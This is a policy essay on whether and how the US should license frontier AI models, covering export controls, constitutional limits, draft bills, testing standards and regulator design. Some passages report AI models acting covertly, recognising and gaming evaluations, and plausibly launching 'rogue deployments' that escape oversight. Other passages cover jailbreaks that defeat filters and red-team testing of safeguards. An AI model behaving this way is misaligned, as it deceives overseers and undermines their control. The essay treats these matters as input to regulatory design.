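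The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil some of a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can sometimes work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly leaves out finished programs. Distillation is also a better reason to stop a rival laboratory from sending millions of questions than to stop a Canadian employee of an American firm from sending ten.

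The letter cited two provisions for its worldwide scope. The first lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using this provision to restrict every foreign person in every country. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for such controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

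Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written when the text was available, called the legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce probably could have stopped Anthropic from sending its weights abroad. But the letter shut off customers' questions and the answers they received, and Commerce's authority over those was much more doubtful.

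No court has ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the letter exceeded the export statute and two other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented it. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual grounds of judicial review, so a future challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

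### How close this came to licensing

In August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes the administration, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government was now deciding what standards new models must meet, who could have early access and when the public could use them. In its view, no single step amounted to licensing, but the combination did. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached a similar conclusion on 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* called the programme a de facto preapproval regime and complained that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to pass.

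The government says that companies join the programme voluntarily and that the June letter was a separate response to a particular danger. Kessler weakened this account at the July hearing. When asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process set out in the order.

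Anthropic needed a licence, in the strict sense, for foreigners to use its models, but the requirement came after release and so worked as a recall. OpenAI faced no legal requirement. It agreed to a government request two weeks after the government took a rival's products off the market, and then waited for approval. For a company in that position, a voluntary review has much the same effect as a compulsory one. The Center for American Progress's claim is therefore right for June and July, but it is harder to judge for the months since, because nobody outside the programme knows whether officials have asked another company to wait or whether any company has refused.

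What happened differed most from a statutory licence in its procedure.

| | Practice in June and July 2026 | A well-drafted statutory licence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None published | Published, apart from test details that would help an attacker |
| Deadline | None for the return of Anthropic's models or the full release of GPT-5.6 | A fixed period, with a rule for what happens if officials miss it |
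| Reasons | A general risk of military use, with no details in the letter | Written findings, with secret evidence open to people who have clearance |
| Appeal | None offered in the letters | A court or tribunal that can reverse the decision |
| Equal treatment | An order for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI | The same tests for every model that meets the trigger |

Equal treatment was especially important because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In February and March it had declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge later called the government's record for those actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026), though in September a divided appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.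 The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about advanced models generally, as Lee noted at the time in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), although some observers saw the June letter as part of the fight with Anthropic. A general concern about advanced models does not explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. If the government had published its criteria, a court could have compared the two cases.

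An informal system can act quickly. If criminals had been using Fable to attack hospitals, a procedure with notice, a hearing and an appeal might have taken weeks. A statute could allow for such emergencies with an order that takes effect at once and lapses after, say, 14 days unless officials justify it to a judge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Under a 14-day limit, Commerce would have had to present its evidence about the jailbreak by 26 June, but it spent that day drawing up a list of approved users instead.

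### Speech and the Constitution

Congress could resolve the doubts about export law by passing a licensing statute, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a deployment licence is a prior restraint, which requires official permission before someone may speak or publish. American courts are most suspicious of this kind of restriction. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government invoked national security.

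The closest precedents are court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 1999 that this requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge their decisions. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may have more freedom to regulate what the code does.

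A limit on training is probably the easiest to defend. The algorithm's source code would have some protection under these cases, so the government could not easily ban its publication. Running that code on 100,000 chips looks more like conduct, which the government may regulate for reasons unrelated to its message, and a compute threshold applies whatever the finished model will say. Dean Ball, whose proposal to regulate companies instead of models is fairly modest, takes a broader view of the First Amendment. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urges lawyers to look for cases that could establish the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI as protected expression. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling that struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers supports his view. It shows that a burden on the means of producing speech can be unconstitutional,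 particularly if it singles out a few publishers.

Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is more contested. The main argument against protection is that no person writes weights or reads them as a message. But scientists publish weights so that other scientists can study them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish his code. A court that gave priority to this exchange might treat a licensing requirement for open-weight release as a prior restraint. The government would then argue that it could never recall a dangerous model after release, which is an unusually good reason to act in advance.

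Restrictions on access affect the most people. Users write and learn with these models, and the First Amendment protects their expression and their right to receive information. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a ban limited to them would be legally safer. But the June letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, who do have such rights, and it led Anthropic to cut off Americans' access. The law on access is still unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

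A licensing requirement could be constitutional even if all of this counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a requirement of advance approval only if the censor had to decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to uphold a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. A law that set no deadline for the regulator's decision would be vulnerable under this test. Allowing a limited release once a deadline had passed would help, though a court might require more. A court would also be more likely to uphold a refusal if the model gave working instructions for a nerve agent than if the regulator disliked its political answers. China's filing rules, which include tests for "socialist core values", would be very unlikely to survive in an American court.

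Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power-plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would almost certainly be such a decision, and the 2018 export statute does not mention AI models. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy. That argument would help the government defend a narrow export control much more than a general licensing system based on the same statute.

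### Four drafts of a power to block models

Several legislators and Anthropic have drafted proposals to give the government authority over model releases. The drafts would mostly let it stop dangerous models without requiring every developer to wait for permission.

Senate majority leader John Thune negotiated a draft AI safety bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that the draft would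 also override state AI laws, and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill, which would make blocking a model much harder. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government would need to show an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce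 Department would inspect the laboratories, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department. Only a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., could then order a suspension, at the department's request.

The bill would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which would rule out a repeat of the June letter. Under the bill, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak threatened harm on that scale. It would have failed if Anthropic's account of the facts is correct, but might have succeeded if Sacks's is.

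The word "imminent" could exclude some of the dangers that licensing is meant to address. In the earlier invented example, a developer's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, twenty times the figure in the draft, but a judge might well refuse to call a 2 per cent chance imminent. The standard works better for a model on the developer's own servers, which the company can switch off when an attack seems near, than for open weights, which others will already have copied by the time a threat is imminent. A legislature could keep the judge's role and the high damage figure but replace "imminent" with a substantial probability of harm, at least for releases that nobody can undo.

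Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The Center for American Progress regards it and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, as early attempts to combine this power with safeguards against its abuse.

A power to block particular releases avoids the delay of reviewing every release. It is also easier to reconcile with the rule against prior restraints, because most releases go ahead without permission. But officials have to learn of a danger in time, and the Kill Switch Act's reporting exception for structured tests could keep them from finding out. Under the Anthropic draft, early warning depends heavily on evaluators paid by a laboratory.

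## The safety standards a licence would enforce

Most of the conditions a licence might impose already appear in safety policies that AI companies have written for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies. The companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promise to test their models for them. As a model approaches a threshold, they are supposed to guard its weights better and add safeguards to its release. A licence would make these promises enforceable and let an outsider judge whether a company had kept them.

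### Protecting the weights

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
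| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Companies do not publish their levels, so outsiders must estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. In one embarrassing lapse in April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the company began the model's limited release.

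SL3 would not stop a rival state, and theft by rival states is a main reason to license hardware and training. But requiring SL5 immediately would halt frontier training, because developers need years to build the facilities and obtain the hardware. A workable licence might require SL3 now and SL4 by a fixed date, and require new data centres to include the construction SL5 will need. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with the riskiest models that companies use internally, and protecting them against the kind of attacker SL4 should stop.

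One simple measure limits how fast data can leave the cluster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so at 1 megabyte a second a thief would need 23 days to copy it. According to the essay, Anthropic has such a limit but enforces it in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The limit does not protect the ideas behind a model. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as RAND pointed out in a later report that extends the security levels to cover such ideas.

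Outside testers need protection too. In March 2026 attackers stole one of the testing organisation METR's keys for using public models, and in May other attackers probed its systems. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near-misses. A law that sent unreleased models to outside testers would also have to set security standards for those testers and for the regulator.

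### Testing abilities, behaviour and safeguards

A test of dangerous abilities should measure what a model can do at its best, so testers try to draw out hidden abilities by giving the model tools, better instructions or extra training. This is called elicitation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that elicitation can raise a model's results significantly and that the developer's own staff are usually best placed to do it. A regulator should therefore ask how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities, as well as how the model scored. Testers could use the same tests at checkpoints during training and before release.

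A model that could attack a bank may still be safe to release if it never would. The regulator would therefore also want evidence of how the model behaves when it works on its own. The developer could submit records of its own use of the model, along with results from simulated workplaces where the model had chances to deceive its users or exceed its permissions.

Methods for judging behaviour are the least developed. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. METR has had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly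 had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. A regulator could hardly accept that finding as a pass, though it does not show that any agent would start one.

Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and closing suspicious accounts. A regulator could test these safeguards by giving skilled people a fixed number of hours, say 200, to get forbidden help from the model. The testers would need to try many approaches, because a filter that stops one technique, like the filter Anthropic added to Fable 5, may not stop others.

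### After release and inside the company

Smith expects testers to miss abilities and flaws in many models, and suggests that developers monitor what users ask and what the model replies. The regulator could check this monitoring by opening ordinary accounts, imitating misuse and timing the developer's response.

A company should not automatically lose its licence over an incident, because companies would then have a reason to hide incidents. The punishable offence should be reporting an incident late or not at all. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A licence should also require companies to report accidents during structured tests, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. For serious cases, METR has outlined what outside investigators should try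 to find out and what access they might need.

The conditions on internal governance would require a company to establish who can stop a training run, whom worried staff can contact and which models it is running. Some of those models never reach customers, such as versions without safeguards kept for testing and models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a company may never evaluate some of these models and recommends a complete inventory.

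| Standard | What the licensee submits | What would count as failing | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Security plan; list of people and systems with access; report by hired attackers | The attackers reach the weights, or a required control is missing | Hardware and development, then for as long as the weights exist |
| Dangerous abilities | Test results and elicitation methods | A model crosses a threshold without matching protections, or the tests were too weak to tell | Training, internal use and release |
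| Behaviour | Results from simulations; records of internal use | Deception or unauthorised actions that the developer cannot explain and correct | Internal use and release |
| Safeguards against misuse | Description of safeguards; results of attempts to defeat them | Skilled testers get forbidden help within their budget | Release |
| Monitoring | Monitoring plan, then regular figures | The developer overlooks misuse that the regulator has staged | After release |
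| Incident reporting | A prompt report and a later explanation | A late, missing or misleading report | All stages |
| Internal governance | Names of responsible officials; channel for warnings; inventory of models | An unlisted model, or retaliation against someone who raised a concern | All stages |

### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out the developer's argument so that a critic can challenge each step. In an invented example, a developer applies to offer a model through an API and claims that no novice will be able to make a nerve agent with its help. It gives three reasons:

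1. In a trial, novices who used the model without its safeguards planned the work no better than novices with only a search engine.
2. If the trial missed something, a filter will block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests.
3. If a dangerous request gets past the filter, staff will stop nine out of ten such users before they can get complete instructions.

The regulator would ask whether the trial had enough people and gave them enough time to learn to use the model. It would also ask whether the filter and the staff fail independently, because their combined miss rate is one request in 1,000 (1/100 × 1/10) only if they do. Someone skilled enough to get past the filter is probably also better at getting past the staff, so the true figure could be closer to one in 100.

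METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a regulator might handle a weak safety case. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. A licensing authority in this position would have to decide whether to refuse a model it believed to be safe. It should probably wait until the developer has repaired the argument, because otherwise developers will learn that they can get a licence with poor evidence.

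Anthropic's August report raised a different problem, because its conclusion depended on whether a number was above or below 2. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates in a separate assessment of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. A licence with a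 numerical limit would have to specify how to calculate the number, and what the developer must do when the range of estimates includes the limit.

### Broad principles or detailed rules

Lawmakers could write these standards as detailed rules or as broad principles. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know exactly how to obey a speed limit and police can easily enforce it, but the limit may be too high in fog. Detailed rules also encourage companies to look for loopholes, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Principles adapt better to new circumstances, but they give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce.

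For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely supervise how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. Reporting rules can be quite detailed from the start, because governments know what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Evaluation requirements should stay general while the methods are changing, and security requirements fall in between. The recommendation assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

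The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois take much the same approach, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a critical first step, but argues that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

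Vague principles cause more trouble in a licensing law than in a disclosure law. A company that misunderstands a principle in SB 53 can still release its model. Under a licensing law, it might wait for months without knowing what would satisfy the regulator, as some Chinese companies have. American courts also distrust permits that leave officials wide discretion. A licensing law would therefore need firm rules on deadlines, reporting and basic security from the start, even if the standard for a model's behaviour stayed general.

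### Who tests models now

The US government already tests models before release under agreements with developers rather than a licensing law. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

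The White House finalised the details of its voluntary tests of hacking ability in August, but an official would not immediately say how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that outsiders could not catch mistakes. It recommends adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money.

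Anthropic has also begun to bring in embedded evaluators, the kind Amodei wants the law to require. They can follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its promises. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). It is paying Accenture, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

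In October Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require the evaluators to remove some sensitive findings. For METR's 11-week *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. A licensing law could let evaluators report everything to the regulator and publish only what is safe to disclose. It could also fund them through a fee on all developers, so that no evaluator depended on money from the company it was judging.

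### Why a pass is weak evidence

Testers often have little time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had API access to it for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. METR set out to assess the model's effect on AI research, not to check whether Anthropic had met any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. Such a test can reveal a danger, but even if it finds none, much about the model remains unexamined.

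Some abilities appear only after release, and testers cannot rule out abilities that depend on software nobody has written yet. The regulator should therefore treat approval as temporary.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

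There is evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users' wishes. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were being tested, so the improvement in real use may be smaller. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer models may be better at recognising tests.

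### Where to set the bar

In an invented example, developers apply for licences to deploy 20 models, two of which are dangerous. A safety test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, it catches 1.8 dangerous models, misses 0.2 and blocks 1.8 of the 18 safe models. Half of the models that fail are therefore safe. About 1.2 per cent of those that pass are dangerous (0.2 out of 16.4), and there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one dangerous model passes.

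The regulator could set a stricter or more lenient bar for the same test, perhaps with these results:

| Bar | Dangerous models caught | Safe models failed | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 2% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Strict | 99% | 40% | 0.02 | 7.2 |

Moving from the lenient bar to the middle one blocks 1.44 more safe models and stops 0.4 more dangerous ones, or 3.6 safe models blocked for each dangerous one stopped. Moving from the middle bar to the strict one blocks 30 more safe models for each additional dangerous one stopped. If blocking a safe model costs society $1 billion, this second move is worthwhile only if the expected harm from a missed dangerous model exceeds $30 billion.

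The best bar therefore depends on the kind of release. A middle or lenient bar may be enough for a model offered through an API, because the developer can switch it off, but publishing weights calls for a strict bar because nobody can recall them.

The proportion of dangerous models also matters. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the middle bar would block 9.9 safe models on average and catch 0.9 dangerous ones. Most refusals would be mistakes, and developers would have good reason to complain. A regulator could reduce the harm from mistaken refusals by letting developers fix the problem and apply again, but it should count the attempts. If its developer changes nothing, a dangerous model with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

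Adding a second, independent test can work better than setting a stricter bar. If the regulator used two tests at the middle bar and refused any model that failed either, it would miss 0.02 dangerous models, the same as with the strict bar, but block 3.4 safe ones instead of 7.2. The gain disappears if both tests overlook the same dangers.

A dangerous model could easily look safe in testing if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If one of the two dangerous models did this, the middle bar would catch it only 10 per cent of the time, and the regulator would miss one dangerous model on average instead of 0.2. Even with the strict bar, the regulator would miss about 0.6 and block 7.2 safe models. To catch such a model, the regulator would need evidence from outside formal tests, such as records of the model's ordinary work inside the company and reports from embedded evaluators.

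## The licensing authority and the risk that it serves incumbents

No American agency has both the legal power to demand internal records from every frontier developer and the specialists to understand those records.

### Where to put the regulator

Smith considers the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency or commission, and finds that none fits well. Commerce already has most of what a licensing authority needs. CAISI tests models, but it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and cannot give companies orders. BIS can refuse export licences and subpoena records, but its staff know more about chip shipments than about testing models. The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories with very fast supercomputers, and many of its scientists are cleared to handle nuclear weapon secrets. Those scientists would be well placed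 to test whether a model could help someone build a bomb, but the department has little experience of regulating software companies.

| Home | Expertise | Powers today | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Model testing at CAISI, licensing at BIS | Strong over exports, otherwise weak | Low; the secretary answers to the president, and the department promotes American industry | Could start within months |
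| Energy | National laboratories | Control of nuclear secrets | Low, though contractors run most of the laboratories | Could test within months; licensing would take longer |
| New agency | Would have to hire | Whatever Congress grants | Usually low, if the president can dismiss its head | A year or more to open |
| Independent commission | Would have to hire | Whatever Congress grants | Higher, with members from both parties serving staggered terms | A year or more to open, then decisions by vote |

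Smith thinks speed may matter most, which counts against setting up a new body. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. A commission's main advantage is that presidents traditionally could not dismiss its members over a disagreement. But the Supreme Court has been weakening that protection, and in 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two federal employment boards while they challenged their dismissals.

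Congress could divide the work instead. CAISI and the national laboratories could test models while a small commission decided on licences. The commission could rely on experienced testers from its first day, and a president who wanted a particular result would have to pressure two bodies.

Another option is a private regulator like FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and a federal commission oversees. According to Shortform's podcast summary *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Amodei and Altman support something similar for AI and Sacks opposes it. A private regulator could pay market salaries, but the money would come from the companies it regulates. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that "regulation should never come from industry", just as a referee should not play for one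 of the teams.

Guha and colleagues raise difficulties that the regulator would face under any of these arrangements. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the full version of their argument, they warn that a rule may not fit the harm that prompted it, and that regulatory aims often conflict. Opening a model to outside scrutiny, for example, can also make it easier to misuse. The government's shortage of technical staff makes such choices harder. Limiting the regulator to catastrophic harms would help, because it would have fewer aims to reconcile and would overlap less with agencies that already oversee medicine or lending, though it would leave everyday harms to them.

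### Staff, money and deadlines

If 40 new models a year need a release licence, the regulator might need about 280 staff. That number of models is consistent with the median forecast of 81 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. If a team of 12 spends three months on each model, ten teams could just keep up with a steady flow of applications. But developers often release rival models within days of each other, so the regulator would need some spare capacity, say 13 teams, or 156 people. Adding 30 inspectors stationed inside companies, 30 more for data centres, and 60 lawyers, analysts and support staff brings the total to 276.

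Staff would cost about $83 million a year at $300,000 each, including benefits and overheads. Renting 1,000 AI chips all year at $2 an hour would cost $17.5 million, and secure buildings and trials with human volunteers might cost another $20 million. The total is about $120 million.

| Body | Annual funding | Main work | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million | Tests by agreement with developers | No |
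| BIS | About $235 million | Export controls on many kinds of goods | Only through export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Research, and tests by agreement | No |
| Licensing authority (estimate) | About $120 million | Compulsory tests, inspections and decisions | Yes |

The figure for CAISI comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and includes part of a temporary loan. The institute estimates that even a limited centre, running basic evaluations and writing basic standards, would need $26 million a year. Britain spends about six times as much as CAISI, although most of the leading models are American. Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reported in July. A draft bill he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise that amount a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

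Hiring staff for the regulator may be harder than funding it. Ordinary federal salaries top out just below $200,000, and frontier companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has exempted some financial regulators from the usual pay scale and could do the same for this one. The regulator could also borrow staff from the companies, but those employees might go easy on a firm they hoped to return to. A long ban on returning would reduce that risk but put off many of the best candidates.

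The effect of a staff shortage at the regulator depends on the deadline rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests that would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Developers could then release models that CAISI lacked the capacity to test in time. Under a licensing law that made developers wait, the same shortage would produce a queue. If the regulator could handle 40 applications a year and received 50 each year, ten would be waiting at the end of the first year and 20 at the end of the second.

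### Inspections and penalties

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when

*G* > *d* × *F*

where *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule, *d* is the chance that the regulator finds out and *F* is the penalty. Suppose a developer could save $200 million by skipping some security work, with a one-in-ten chance of detection. The penalty would have to be at least $2 billion to deter it. If inspectors and whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to one in two, $400 million would be enough.

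American bills have proposed fines of up to $1 million a day. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. That is about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine would take less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $1.95 billion. A fine of $1 million a day would take more than five years to reach that amount. Anthropic's own proposal would also tie penalties to revenue, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*.

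| Power | What it would mainly deter | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection without notice | Unlisted models and false reports | Inspectors may not understand what they see |
| Suspension of a licence | Carrying on after the regulator has found a breach | Customers may depend on the model; published weights stay in use |
| Fines tied to revenue | Saving money on tests or security | A start-up may have little revenue to lose |
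| Prison for individuals | Lying to officials, or knowingly training without a licence | Prosecutors must prove intent, and most accidents involve none |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Any breach that several employees would have to keep quiet about | Staff cannot report a danger they have not noticed |

Suspension may be the harshest of these penalties for a company. Stopping all of Anthropic's sales, for example, would cost it far more each day than any proposed daily fine.

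Whistleblowers are especially useful in this industry because many breaches would leave no trace outside the company. In large cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would have to let employees report confidential information without breaking their contracts.

### The charge that licensing protects large firms

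*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb, especially those selling a single family of models, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, which supports part of this argument. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. Suppose these duties, plus security and legal work, cost $20 million a year whatever the company's size. Anthropic would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the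 same point about staff, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process.

Large firms can also influence the rules. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun spending on politics as well. A regulator would also depend on these companies for much of its knowledge, and might come to share their view of the risks without anyone acting improperly.

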